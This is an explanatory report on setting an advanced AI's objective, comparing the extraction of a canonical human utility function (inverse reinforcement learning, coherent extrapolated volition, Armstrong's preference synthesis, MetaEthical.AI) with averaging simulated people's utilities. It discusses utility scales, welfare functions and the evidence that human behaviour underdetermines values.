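# Averaging Human Utilities or Finding One Human Utility Function: Two Ways to Set an AI's Objective

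## Two ways to turn human values into an AI's goal

Many designs for advanced AI assume a system with an explicit objective. The system predicts the results of each available action, scores them, and takes the action with the best expected score. It has no reason to protect anything that the scoring rule leaves out. An obvious remedy is to give the AI human values before it becomes too capable to control. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm considered this remedy in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify, so nobody yet knows what to write into the rule.

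Two families of proposals try to deal with this. The first is to find a single utility function that describes what a person, or humanity as a whole, values, and give it to the AI. The second is to have the AI simulate people, ask them how good each possible future is, and average their answers, without trying to state human values. Both take their terms from decision theory and welfare economics, and some of their problems are already present in those terms.

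### Utility functions and their scales

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and is indifferent between outcomes with equal ones. It also has to account for preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. The average payout is $180, yet a cautious person might well prefer a certain $170. A utility function can represent her preference because she multiplies each prize's utility, rather than its dollar amount, by its probability. The sum of these products is the gamble's expected utility.

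Suppose that a town has an empty field and three plans for it: a park, housing, or half of each. Ann likes the park best and the housing least, and her utilities are 10 for the park, 6 for the split and 0 for the housing. The council can adopt the split now or hold a vote, which the park's supporters win with some probability p and the housing's supporters win otherwise. The vote has an expected utility of 10p for Ann, against a certain 6 for the split, so she wants the vote whenever the park's chance is above 60%. Here is what happens to that threshold when someone rewrites her numbers:

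| Ann's scale | Park | Split | Housing | She prefers the vote if the park's chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| Add 5 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 60% |
| Multiply by 3 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 60% |
| Square | 100 | 36 | 0 | 36% |

Adding a constant b to every utility adds b to the expected utility of every option, and multiplying every utility by a positive number a multiplies every expected utility by a. Neither operation changes the ranking of the options, however many outcomes there are. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the three plans but describes an Ann who is more willing to take risks, and who would accept a vote that the park had only a 40% chance of winning.

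Every scale that represents Ann's preferences puts the split six tenths of the way up from the housing to the park. The zero point can change from scale to scale, so Ann's 0 for housing doesn't mean she thinks housing is worthless, just as 0 degrees Celsius doesn't mean there is no heat. Her preferences also don't make the park "twice as good" as anything.

Economists once doubted that utilities did more than rank outcomes. If they only rank outcomes, they have no meaningful expected value, and the advice to maximise expected utility is empty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits Frank Ramsey with solving this problem in 1926, when he pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than the order of the outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In Ann's case, her ranking of the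 three plans doesn't show whether the split is nearly as good as the park or barely better than the housing, but the 60% threshold shows where it falls between them.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is conditional. It applies to a person whose preferences between gambles meet four requirements:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
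- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble does not change which of them the person prefers.

Such a person has a utility function whose expected value always agrees with her preferences. Any other function that also does this differs from it only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The proof also gives a way to find the utilities, starting by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Ann's utility for the split is 0.6, which is her number for the split in the first row of the table, divided by ten.

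The numbers summarise what Ann prefers. They don't measure how happy she is, and using them doesn't imply that she does sums in her head. She may prefer the park for the sake of her neighbours' children, or to protect newts.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function turns the utilities of many people into one number for each outcome. Ann's neighbour Ben has the opposite preferences, with utilities of 0 for the park, 6 for the split and 10 for the housing. Averaging his utilities with Ann's gives 5, 6 and 5, so the split wins although it is neither person's first choice.

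If Ann's preferences are written on the tripled scale, the averages become 15, 12 and 5, and the park wins. Ann makes the same choices on either scale, so observing her can't distinguish the two. Adding 5 to her numbers would not have changed the winner, because it raises all three averages by the same amount. Decision theory leaves the size of each person's unit open because it makes no difference to that person's choices. But when several people's utilities are added together, the size of each person's unit helps determine whose preferences prevail.

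For Ann and Ben, it does not matter whether the welfare function adds or averages, because the average is the sum divided by two. The two rules can rank futures differently when one future contains more people than another. If a town has ten people with a utility of 8 each, and ten newcomers could join at 5 each without affecting anyone else, admitting them would raise the sum from 80 to 130 but lower the average from 8 to 6.5. An AI that maximised the sum would therefore admit the newcomers, while one that maximised the average would keep them out. The average would also rise if people below it disappeared, provided that nobody else's utility changed.

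The sum has its own oddity, because the zero point now matters. If we subtract 6 from everybody's utility, no individual's choices change, but the newcomers now lower the total from 20 to 10. Anyone who uses a sum has to decide at what level of utility an extra life adds nothing, and the theorem doesn't determine that level.

### What "canonical" can mean

The extraction route involves finding a canonical human utility function, a single function claimed to correctly state what a person, or humanity, values. At least three different claims fit this description, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

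The most modest claim is that each person has one true utility function, or rather one family of functions that differ only in scale. Ann's function could still be the opposite of Ben's. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, discussed in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, also deals with one person at a time, but it aims for an "adequate" function rather than a true one. The episode describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. Armstrong therefore wants to identify a person's partial preferences and synthesise a utility function from them, which is closer to building one than to finding one.

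A much bolder claim is that all humans share one utility function, so Ann and Ben disagree about the field only because at least one of them is mistaken about the facts or about what they really value. If this were true, there would be little left to combine. The shared function would still have to rank whole futures, because two people who each want the last seat on the bus have the same wish in one sense but are still in conflict.

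The remaining version relies on extrapolation, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this type, which they call ideal preference theories, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known proposal to build an AI on one. Extrapolation alone does not determine how many utility functions result. Ann and Ben might each reach a settled view and still disagree about the field.

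Finding every living person's true utility function would still leave billions of functions with no common scale. Combining them would require a welfare function, just as it would if people had been asked for their utilities. Extracting utility functions avoids the need to combine them only if people already share one function or would converge on one.

### The question of 2012

In 2012, Dolores contrasted the two routes in *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, posted on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. ("FAI" is Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for people.) The post responded to *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser's list of open research problems. Dolores took Muehlhauser's passage on safe goals to be about analysing human values until they could be expressed as a clean mathematical function that is universal across humans, and thought this enormously difficult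 and possibly impossible.

Muehlhauser had been more guarded. He called it a natural approach to give an AI a utility function that accurately represents an extrapolation of what humans want, but granted that humans do not seem to have coherent utility functions. He thought it far from clear that extrapolated values would converge, and asked whether one would need to scan the values of all humans or only some. So Dolores was arguing against the claim that humans share a utility function, which the essay does not make, although the doubt about coherence also applies to the essay's weaker claims.

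The alternative in the question was an "average bounded utility maximizer". The AI would build models of all the people, run them through the future it forecast for each choice, and ask them how they were doing. It would sum each person's answers over time, average the totals across people, and choose the future with the highest result. Dolores wanted the utilities bounded, meaning that no answer could exceed a fixed limit, to protect against the "utility monster", a being that gains so much from every resource that a maximiser would give it everything. A person's present self also had to recognise the future self as the same person. The approach was attractive for its robustness, since Dolores expected that even if human values were inconsistent, most people would end up happy with their lives and nobody would end up wireheaded, meaning kept in artificial bliss by direct stimulation of the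 brain.

This proposal uses "utility" to mean something like satisfaction with life. When a commenter objected that people cannot report their utility functions, Dolores replied that people who don't know their utility function may still know roughly how satisfied they are with life, and elsewhere called the word a shorthand. A satisfaction score and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can disagree about the same act. In Dolores's example, a person chooses to try heroin, and the AI intervenes because it predicts that this will drastically lower the person's long-term satisfaction. A rule based on the person's preferences at that moment might have allowed the choice. This difference between the two routes is easy to miss because both sides use the same word.

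In the top reply, a commenter disputed the contrast itself, pointing out that the proposal still constructs a single utility function to represent everyone's welfare. Muehlhauser was talking about that kind of function, the commenter said, so the proposal fits into his plan and does not replace it. The commenter also raised objections about scales, changing populations and changed preferences. Another commenter added that the usual approach already involved a lot of work on human utility functions, whether individual ones or a template that genes and experience fill in for each person, and that Dolores had not made this work any easier.

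The reply is right that an AI that maximises the average has a single utility function, which is the average itself. Dolores's design, like Muehlhauser's, allows only one objective. The routes differ in where that single function comes from. On the extraction route, it is supposed to exist already in people, as they are or as they would become, and the task is to discover it. Averaging does not require human values to agree, because it produces one number either way.

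If a canonical utility function exists, two competent teams working separately should find the same one, except perhaps for its scale, and if their answers differ, at least one team has made a mistake. Two teams that average utilities could agree on every fact about Ann and Ben, make no factual mistakes, and still build AIs that do different things with the field, because one team wrote Ann's utilities in larger units. Extraction can fail because no canonical function exists. Averaging always returns an answer, but that answer may depend more on the designers' choices of scale and weighting than on anyone's values.

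The distinction between the two approaches is less sharp in practice. Armstrong's synthesis requires choosing how to reconcile one person's conflicting preferences, so some of the unity is constructed even for a single person. Averaging also depends on discovery, since the simulated Ann has to answer as the real Ann would.

### The steps that any proposal has to take

Whichever route they prefer, designers face much the same decisions.

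1. They have to settle what counts as evidence of a person's values. They can infer a function from what people do or would want on reflection, in which case they need some reason to think that this evidence singles out one function and not many. Or they can ask simulated people, and then the wording of the question and the meaning of the answer carry the weight.
2. They have to decide whose judgement counts and from what moment. An AI powerful enough to reshape the world can reshape the people who judge it, so Ann's verdict on a future may depend on whether the AI consults her as she is now or as she will be by then. People who do not yet exist need a rule as well.
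3. They have to put different people's numbers on one scale, which the numbers themselves do not supply.
4. They have to choose a rule for combining the numbers, and with it who loses when people want incompatible things.
5. They have to check the stand-ins against real people, since an error in the simulated Ann passes straight into the objective.
6. They have to get the result into a system that someone can actually train. With language models, that means turning the recorded preferences of many people into a training signal.

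## Extracting a single human utility function

Nobody can observe a person's utility function directly, so every extraction method needs evidence, such as choices, wishes or brain activity, and a rule for turning that evidence into a function. Advocates hope to extract a function that corrects for people's ignorance and errors, doesn't depend on what they happen to say when asked, and is explicit enough to examine before an AI acts on it.

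### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. A reward function gives points for each step of what happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function, and a program learns to behave in ways that collect many points. In the inverse version, the designer supplies a record of someone's actions, a model of what each action leads to, a set of candidate reward functions and an assumption about how well the person chooses. For each candidate, the program works out what a person with those rewards would probably do. It then favours the candidates that make the recorded behaviour likely.

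Suppose Ann can walk to work along the street in 10 minutes or through the woods in 14. Every candidate reward function subtracts one point per minute and adds v points for the trees, so only v is unknown. Ann walks through the woods. If she always takes the route with the higher reward, v − 14 is at least −10, so the trees are worth at least 4 points to her. When a closed gate lengthens the woodland walk to 20 minutes, she switches to the street, so the trees are worth at most 10 points.

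Real people are less consistent. Suppose the gate reopens and Ann takes the woods on eight mornings out of ten. No fixed v explains this if she always picks the better route, so a common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In one standard formula, the odds that she takes the woods are e^(β(v − 4)), where β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. Odds of four to one make β(v − 4) about 1.4, so the trees are worth about 5.4 points if β is 1 and about 9.5 if β is 0.25. Observing her choices between walks of other lengths would help to separate β from v, but only if the formula is right. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong cites a proof he co-wrote that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is.

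False beliefs cause a different problem. If Ann walks through the woods because she thinks they are a short cut, the calculation treats her mistake about distance as a preference for woods. A better program would also estimate her beliefs. Its designer would still have to decide how to treat her preference for that route, which she would drop if she looked at a map.

### What people would want under better conditions

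Ideal preference theories tell the designer to use the preference she would have after looking at the map.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this approach partly because people know so little about their own desires. They describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the picture they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the other picture instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some praised a smile although they had picked a solemn face. The experiment is good evidence against trusting people's explanations of their choices, but it doesn't show that their first choice was a mistake.

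People also have desires about their desires. In an example from Muehlhauser and Helm, Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. Someone who inferred her values only from watching her eat would conclude that she values cake. An ideal preference theory starts with both desires, adds whatever facts Mary lacks, and adjusts her particular preferences and her general policies to each other until they no longer conflict. Philosophers call this end state reflective equilibrium, and the theory's output is the set of values she holds there.

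Muehlhauser and Helm expect several benefits. An AI built on such values would leave room for moral progress instead of freezing today's values. Reflection may remove contradictions within a person's values and leave simpler ones that are easier to specify. It may also make different people's values more alike. If one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. This example works because the two men's desires depend on a factual belief, but Ann's and Ben's may not.

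Muehlhauser and Helm leave open which method of extrapolation to use, whether it would lead to a unique set of final values, and whether a computer could run it without doing unacceptable harm. Their most concrete suggestion concerns learning a utility function from behaviour. Nielsen and Jensen had already done this with inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random deviations from a true function. Muehlhauser and Helm propose a cause for the deviations. The brain has a "model-based" system, which evaluates actions by predicting their results, and "model-free" systems, which need less computation and repeat whatever worked before. Each person may have a hidden utility function in the model-based system, obscured by habits from the model-free systems. Researchers could then use neuroscience to predict when people will act from habit instead of deliberation, and discount those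 choices.

They offer this as a possibility and a preliminary step. Even if the deliberative system turns out to be more consistent, a person might not endorse its values. For example, someone can plan revenge carefully and regret it for the rest of their life.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied extrapolation to humanity as a whole. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and would have an AI work from people's volitions. The AI would start from a detailed model of each person's mind and change the circumstances in four ways:

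- People know more. Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks spends another week on the problem and finds a simpler way.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
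- They have grown up farther together. The AI models people as they would develop in one another's company, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI also has to respect people's wishes about which of their desires should count, and about how to interpret the result.

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, as when a person might develop in several directions and want different things in each. Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky called the measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

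They help define "coherent". Wishes cohere where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that our distant future selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should keep the options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

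Yudkowsky partly withdrew this rule for disagreement in the same paper. He decided that he had been describing a pleasant world to live in, when he should have been describing a starting point from which humanity could choose something else. A starting rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. So he made the rules about coherence optional and suggested that a strong enough win might rewrite the whole procedure. In this version, the first AI would work out what people, suitably extrapolated, want to run in its place. That might be a legislature or a constitution, and need not be a utility function. Yudkowsky also wrote that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions" and that it was quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to find.

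CEV therefore assumes less than the idea that all humans share one utility function, since it needs agreement only on some questions. It still has the problem of scale, because weighing a strong wish of a few people against a weak wish of many people requires an interpersonal comparison.

In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted CEV as the starting goal of a Friendly AI. Arbital's later entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the basic idea but calls it far too hard for any project's first attempt, because the mission is open-ended, the goal is recursive, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and loaded with values. It says the first AI should perform some limited task, and people could agree in advance to attempt CEV with the second.

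The entry lists three directions of extrapolation for a single person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. It doesn't include growing up farther together, a condition that Muehlhauser and Helm had singled out as especially vulnerable.

The treatment of disagreement is also simpler. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes oppose being turned into paperclips but differ on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a bad definition of extrapolation and should rethink it. This makes the assumption of coherence hard to refute, because any failure to find agreement can be blamed on the definition. Arbital does warn that a project on its twelfth definition should worry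 that it has only found one whose flaws are hidden.

An AI that maximises an objective doesn't leave things alone by default. If its objective doesn't include pizza toppings, it has no reason to preserve anyone's choice of them while it pursues something else. To protect that choice, the objective has to include people's shared wish to choose their own pizza. In the case of the field, a similar wish would return the decision to the town, and Ann and Ben would have to settle it by whatever means they already have.

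Minorities can still have influence in Arbital's account, which borrows Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". Each participant has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to it, so a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could prevail over a mostly indifferent majority. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that an objection from Thomas Cederborg ruled out one version, in which a randomly chosen participant would become dictator if negotiations failed. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everybody else, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand all the resources in exchange for not doing harm.

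Arbital's entry adds a safeguard in case most people would accept the enslavement of artificial minds even after extrapolation. The AI first works out everyone's CEV, then checks it against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, who can approve or reject it but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI recalculates it without any part of a person's extrapolated will that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. If they reject this version too, the AI shuts down. The safeguard gives contributors a veto that nobody else has, although Yudkowsky had insisted in the 2004 paper that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

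### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's agenda starts from the preferences a person already has. Since behaviour alone can't identify them, he looks for them in the person's mental models. Someone going to the cinema may imagine the evening with a friend and without one, and think the first better. This is a partial preference, because the comparison leaves out almost everything else about the world. To find such comparisons, the AI needs to understand how people picture and judge events, which *Ultra-simplified research agenda* calls a human theory of mind. People have this understanding by instinct but can't easily spell it out, so programmers would have to build it in deliberately.

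The synthesis takes many partial preferences, each weighted by its strength. It groups similar ones and extends them to cases the person hasn't considered. By default it adds up preferences about the world. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, then raise or lower the weights.

Suppose Carl is deciding whether to visit his mother on Sunday. He wants her to have company (weight 4), but he prefers a quiet day to a long drive (weight 3), and it pleases him that his brother will have to go if he doesn't (weight 2). Staying at home wins by 5 to 4. But Carl also wishes he weren't petty towards his brother. If that wish has a weight of 2, it cancels the pleasure, and the visit wins by 4 to 3. If its weight is only 0.5, staying at home still wins, by 4.5 to 4. Carl's wish to be less petty doesn't automatically prevail, and the outcome depends on how accurately the AI has measured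 the weights.

Armstrong combines preferences about one's own identity differently, because he considers them more fragile. Suppose a person wants to be both honest and brave. A life that scores 9 for honesty and 1 for bravery has the same sum as one that scores 5 for each, but a rule that gives most weight to the lower score ranks the balanced life higher. Armstrong's defaults guarantee that the process reaches some answer, though a person's meta-preferences can override many of these defaults.

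*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot answers the same question in several phrasings, and the procedure records the average weight and the variation. The robot would rather an egg didn't move along the belt, but has no view on whether an egg is better on the belt or off it. The procedure fills this gap by giving the on-belt and off-belt situations the same average value, so some positions on the belt get a positive utility, which makes no sense. These values would have remained if the robot didn't happen to have a meta-preference that only the bins should matter.

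In the same example, the robot's existing preferences don't settle how to extend them to new cases. When purple cubes arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or use spare bins for intermediate objects. Armstrong regards filling such gaps as the hardest part of the work, harder than resolving contradictions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines an elected leader who begins to act like an authoritarian. People have views on resisting tyranny and on tolerating bad election results, but may have none on a case that resembles both. He concludes that an AI should avoid futures so exotic that our moral categories no longer apply, even if it transforms the world in other ways.

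Armstrong's method and ideal preference theories differ most over simplicity. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that reflection will make values simpler and bring different people's values closer together. Armstrong sees both as warning signs. A person with no strong preferences about anything is perfectly consistent, so a search for equilibrium can succeed by discarding what she cares about. If very different minds all end up with similar values, the process has discarded much of the information that went into it. He would accept a less elegant result to preserve the complexity of people's values. He still wants the method to produce a utility function because he expects other kinds of preferences to drift, or to make their owners lose value through inconsistency.

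This dispute can't be settled by checking which method recovers the true utility function, because Armstrong doesn't claim that there is one. A more basic objection to the weights is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises utility representations for neglecting this possibility. If Carl's duty to his mother and his love of quiet are incommensurable, the method has imposed the weights 4 and 3 on him.

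The result covers one person. For a whole population, *combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up everyone's functions, weighted by intensity, but notes that this is difficult because many preferences concern how other people behave or what they experience. Extending Armstrong's approach to a population also requires a welfare function.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI includes the welfare function from the start. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces MetaEthical.AI as a complete ethical goal for an AI, written in program code. The paper assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it.

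The AI looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements. This is a description in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices whose steps match the brain's physical steps. Many descriptions might fit, and Ku's criteria favour those that summarise the brain's workings compactly and make the person as coherent and rational as possible. The AI then works out what the person's concepts refer to, so that it can express her preferences in terms of events in the world.

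The next stage is to extrapolate what *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* calls a "rational utility function", the one a brain would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own standards. The AI simulates many ways in which the person might develop. A future Mary who gives up cake because of her own principles would count for much more than one who loses her taste for it after a blow to the head, because the second change has nothing to do with her standards for deciding what to value. The AI uses a welfare function to combine the utility functions of all these possible Marys, and then uses a welfare function again to combine the results for different people.

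So Ku's design uses averaging, or at least compromise, even in the part that extracts one person's values. It combines the two approaches in this report, and it shows that a single utility function for Mary may itself be a compromise among several versions of her.

One reader asked how the AI could tell a distortion from a value, since the same preference may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. The AI would then need a way to identify those standards. Another reader pointed out that the welfare function only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ann's 60% threshold provides the missing information for a single person. Ku accepted the point and planned to have the utility functions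 rank lotteries too.

Nobody can run the program as specified. Ku thought that all of it was computable except one measure of complexity, which could be approximated, but that the computation might grow "super-duper exponentially". About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Ku said in the discussion of a 2021 talk, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, that the aim was a definition as philosophically correct as possible, which a practical AI would approximate.

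### Checking the objective before an AI uses it

An explicit objective should at least be open to inspection. Muehlhauser and Helm make this a condition of safety, because a system that learns ethics from examples may pick up a pattern its teachers never noticed. Anyone can read Ku's code and dispute a definition in it. But readers can't tell which futures a definition of human values would favour without looking at the output.

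Arbital illustrates the difficulty by imagining a CEV project in ancient Greece. If the Greeks look at the result and find no glorious deaths in battle, they may be horrified and overrule it, even though extrapolation was meant to correct views like theirs. If they refuse to look, a programming error could destroy their world. The entry suggests a compromise in which one person examines the result and can only answer "proceed" or "stop". To keep a rejected result from leaking to the programmers, that person might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

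## Why human behaviour may not fix one utility function

The search for a person's one correct utility function could fail in several ways. Her choices may contradict each other, so that no function fits them, or they may fit many functions equally well. She may also settle on different values depending on how she reflects.

### Contradictory choices

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give New York a higher number than itself. Francene also pays to trade her ticket for one she prefers, so a series of trades can leave her with her original ticket and less money. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. That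 ranking keeps two of her three preferences, as do two other rankings.

Muehlhauser and Helm survey evidence that real people are inconsistent too. Describing the same options differently changes which one people choose. The brain seems to record value relative to a shifting reference point, such as whether the person already owns the object. Moral judgements can change with the smell of fresh bread. People also misjudge their own motives. In one experiment, a patient's brain halves had been disconnected, and researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half. He got up and walked away. When they asked why, he said that he wanted a drink from the fridge. He answered with the left half, which hadn't received the command.

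The swapped-photograph experiment comes from Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They tested 120 people on 15 pairs of faces and swapped the pictures for three of the pairs. For these three, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the opposite photograph behind each card, and he slid the copy across the table while covering the original with his sleeve. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the participants as men, but 70 of them were women.

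Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even participants with unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed raised the overall figure to at most 26%. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

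Some explanations were certainly invented, because they mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave the real reason for the original choice. Muehlhauser and Helm treat a remark about a woman's smile as an invention, but Johansson and colleagues quote a remark about a smile as an example of a truthful report. The participant made it while looking at a solemn face, so it must have referred to the smiling one she had originally picked.

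According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have replicated choice blindness with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some swaps.

Someone can miss a swap without having contradictory preferences, since she may not have cared much which face she got. Changes in later preferences are a bigger problem for extracting a utility function. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have come to like the rejected option more after a swap. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found an opposite error, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had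 reached it by an incorrect action. This also changed their later preferences. A team could therefore infer a different utility function for the same person depending on whether it tested her before or after such an episode. But people's views on murder may be harder to change than their views on photographs.

*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an early forum post, argues for a different model of human choice, called decision field theory. Suppose one action gains 200 if event X happens and loses 200 if event Y does, while another loses 500 in X and gains 500 in Y. If X and Y are equally likely, both actions have an expected value of zero. In the model, a person leans towards the first action while thinking about X and towards the second while thinking about Y. Her attention moves between the events and her preference builds up until one action passes a threshold,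 so she can choose either action even when the payoffs stay the same. A utility function could still be a good approximation of her behaviour.

A commenter replied that economists predict behaviour quite well with much simpler utility models, such as when they predict that people will buy less of something if its price rises. But that prediction only requires most buyers to respond in the same direction, while an AI that acts on Ann's utility function needs to know how much she values one thing compared with another.

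Muehlhauser and Helm's hidden utility function would help if habits cause most of the contradictions in a person's behaviour. But an observer can't tell from a record of that behaviour that her deliberate choices, rather than her habits, reveal her values.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

Suppose researchers could predict exactly what Ann would do in every possible situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that these predictions wouldn't tell them what she wants. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair of p and R fits Ann if p(R) is what she does.

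Any reward function can be part of an account that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces Ann's behaviour anyway. Here are four accounts that predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What Ann values | How she chooses | How an AI would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Doing whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly | Keep her doing it |
| Not doing whatever she does at each moment | As badly as possible | Stop her doing it |
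| Nothing | By fixed rules that ignore value | No action is better than another |
| Trees, time, friends and much else | Fairly well, with some biases | Protect these things and correct her mistakes |

We can build another account from the last one by reversing every value in R and having the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel, so Ann's behaviour stays the same, but in this account she hates everything she loves in the last one.

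Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In every account that fits Ann, running the planner on the reward function generates her behaviour. So an account can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. The three crude accounts are barely longer than that program, because each only adds a short instruction to it, such as "give one point for doing what this program does".

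The sensible account probably needs much more information, because it has to specify how far each choice departs from what Ann really wants. For example, a bias called anchoring lets irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for something. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so recording that Ann has the bias isn't enough. Suppose each crude account takes 100 bits more than a description of her behaviour alone, and the sensible one takes 10,000 bits more than that description. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so it would favour each crude account over the sensible one by a factor of 2 to the power of 9,900.

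Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account of human behaviour is longer than the simplest ones. As evidence, they cite people's disagreements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple rule that separates values from biases. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in one character. Even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, its mirror image would still be a problem. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the mirror image would be almost as simple.

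They also show that an AI can't make itself safe by choosing a cautious policy. Suppose that under some reward function the best policy scores 10 and the worst scores −10. A policy that scores x then falls 10 − x short of the best. If Ann's reward function is the reverse, the same policy scores −x and falls 10 + x short. These shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more, half the largest possible loss.

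### Adding assumptions about rationality

People can work out what others want, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and suggest that designers build some into the AI.

In one example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob bets as though his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her call fits either goal, though the two are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could inspect her thought process might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would have to know which brain activity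 represented the cards, and that requires further assumptions.

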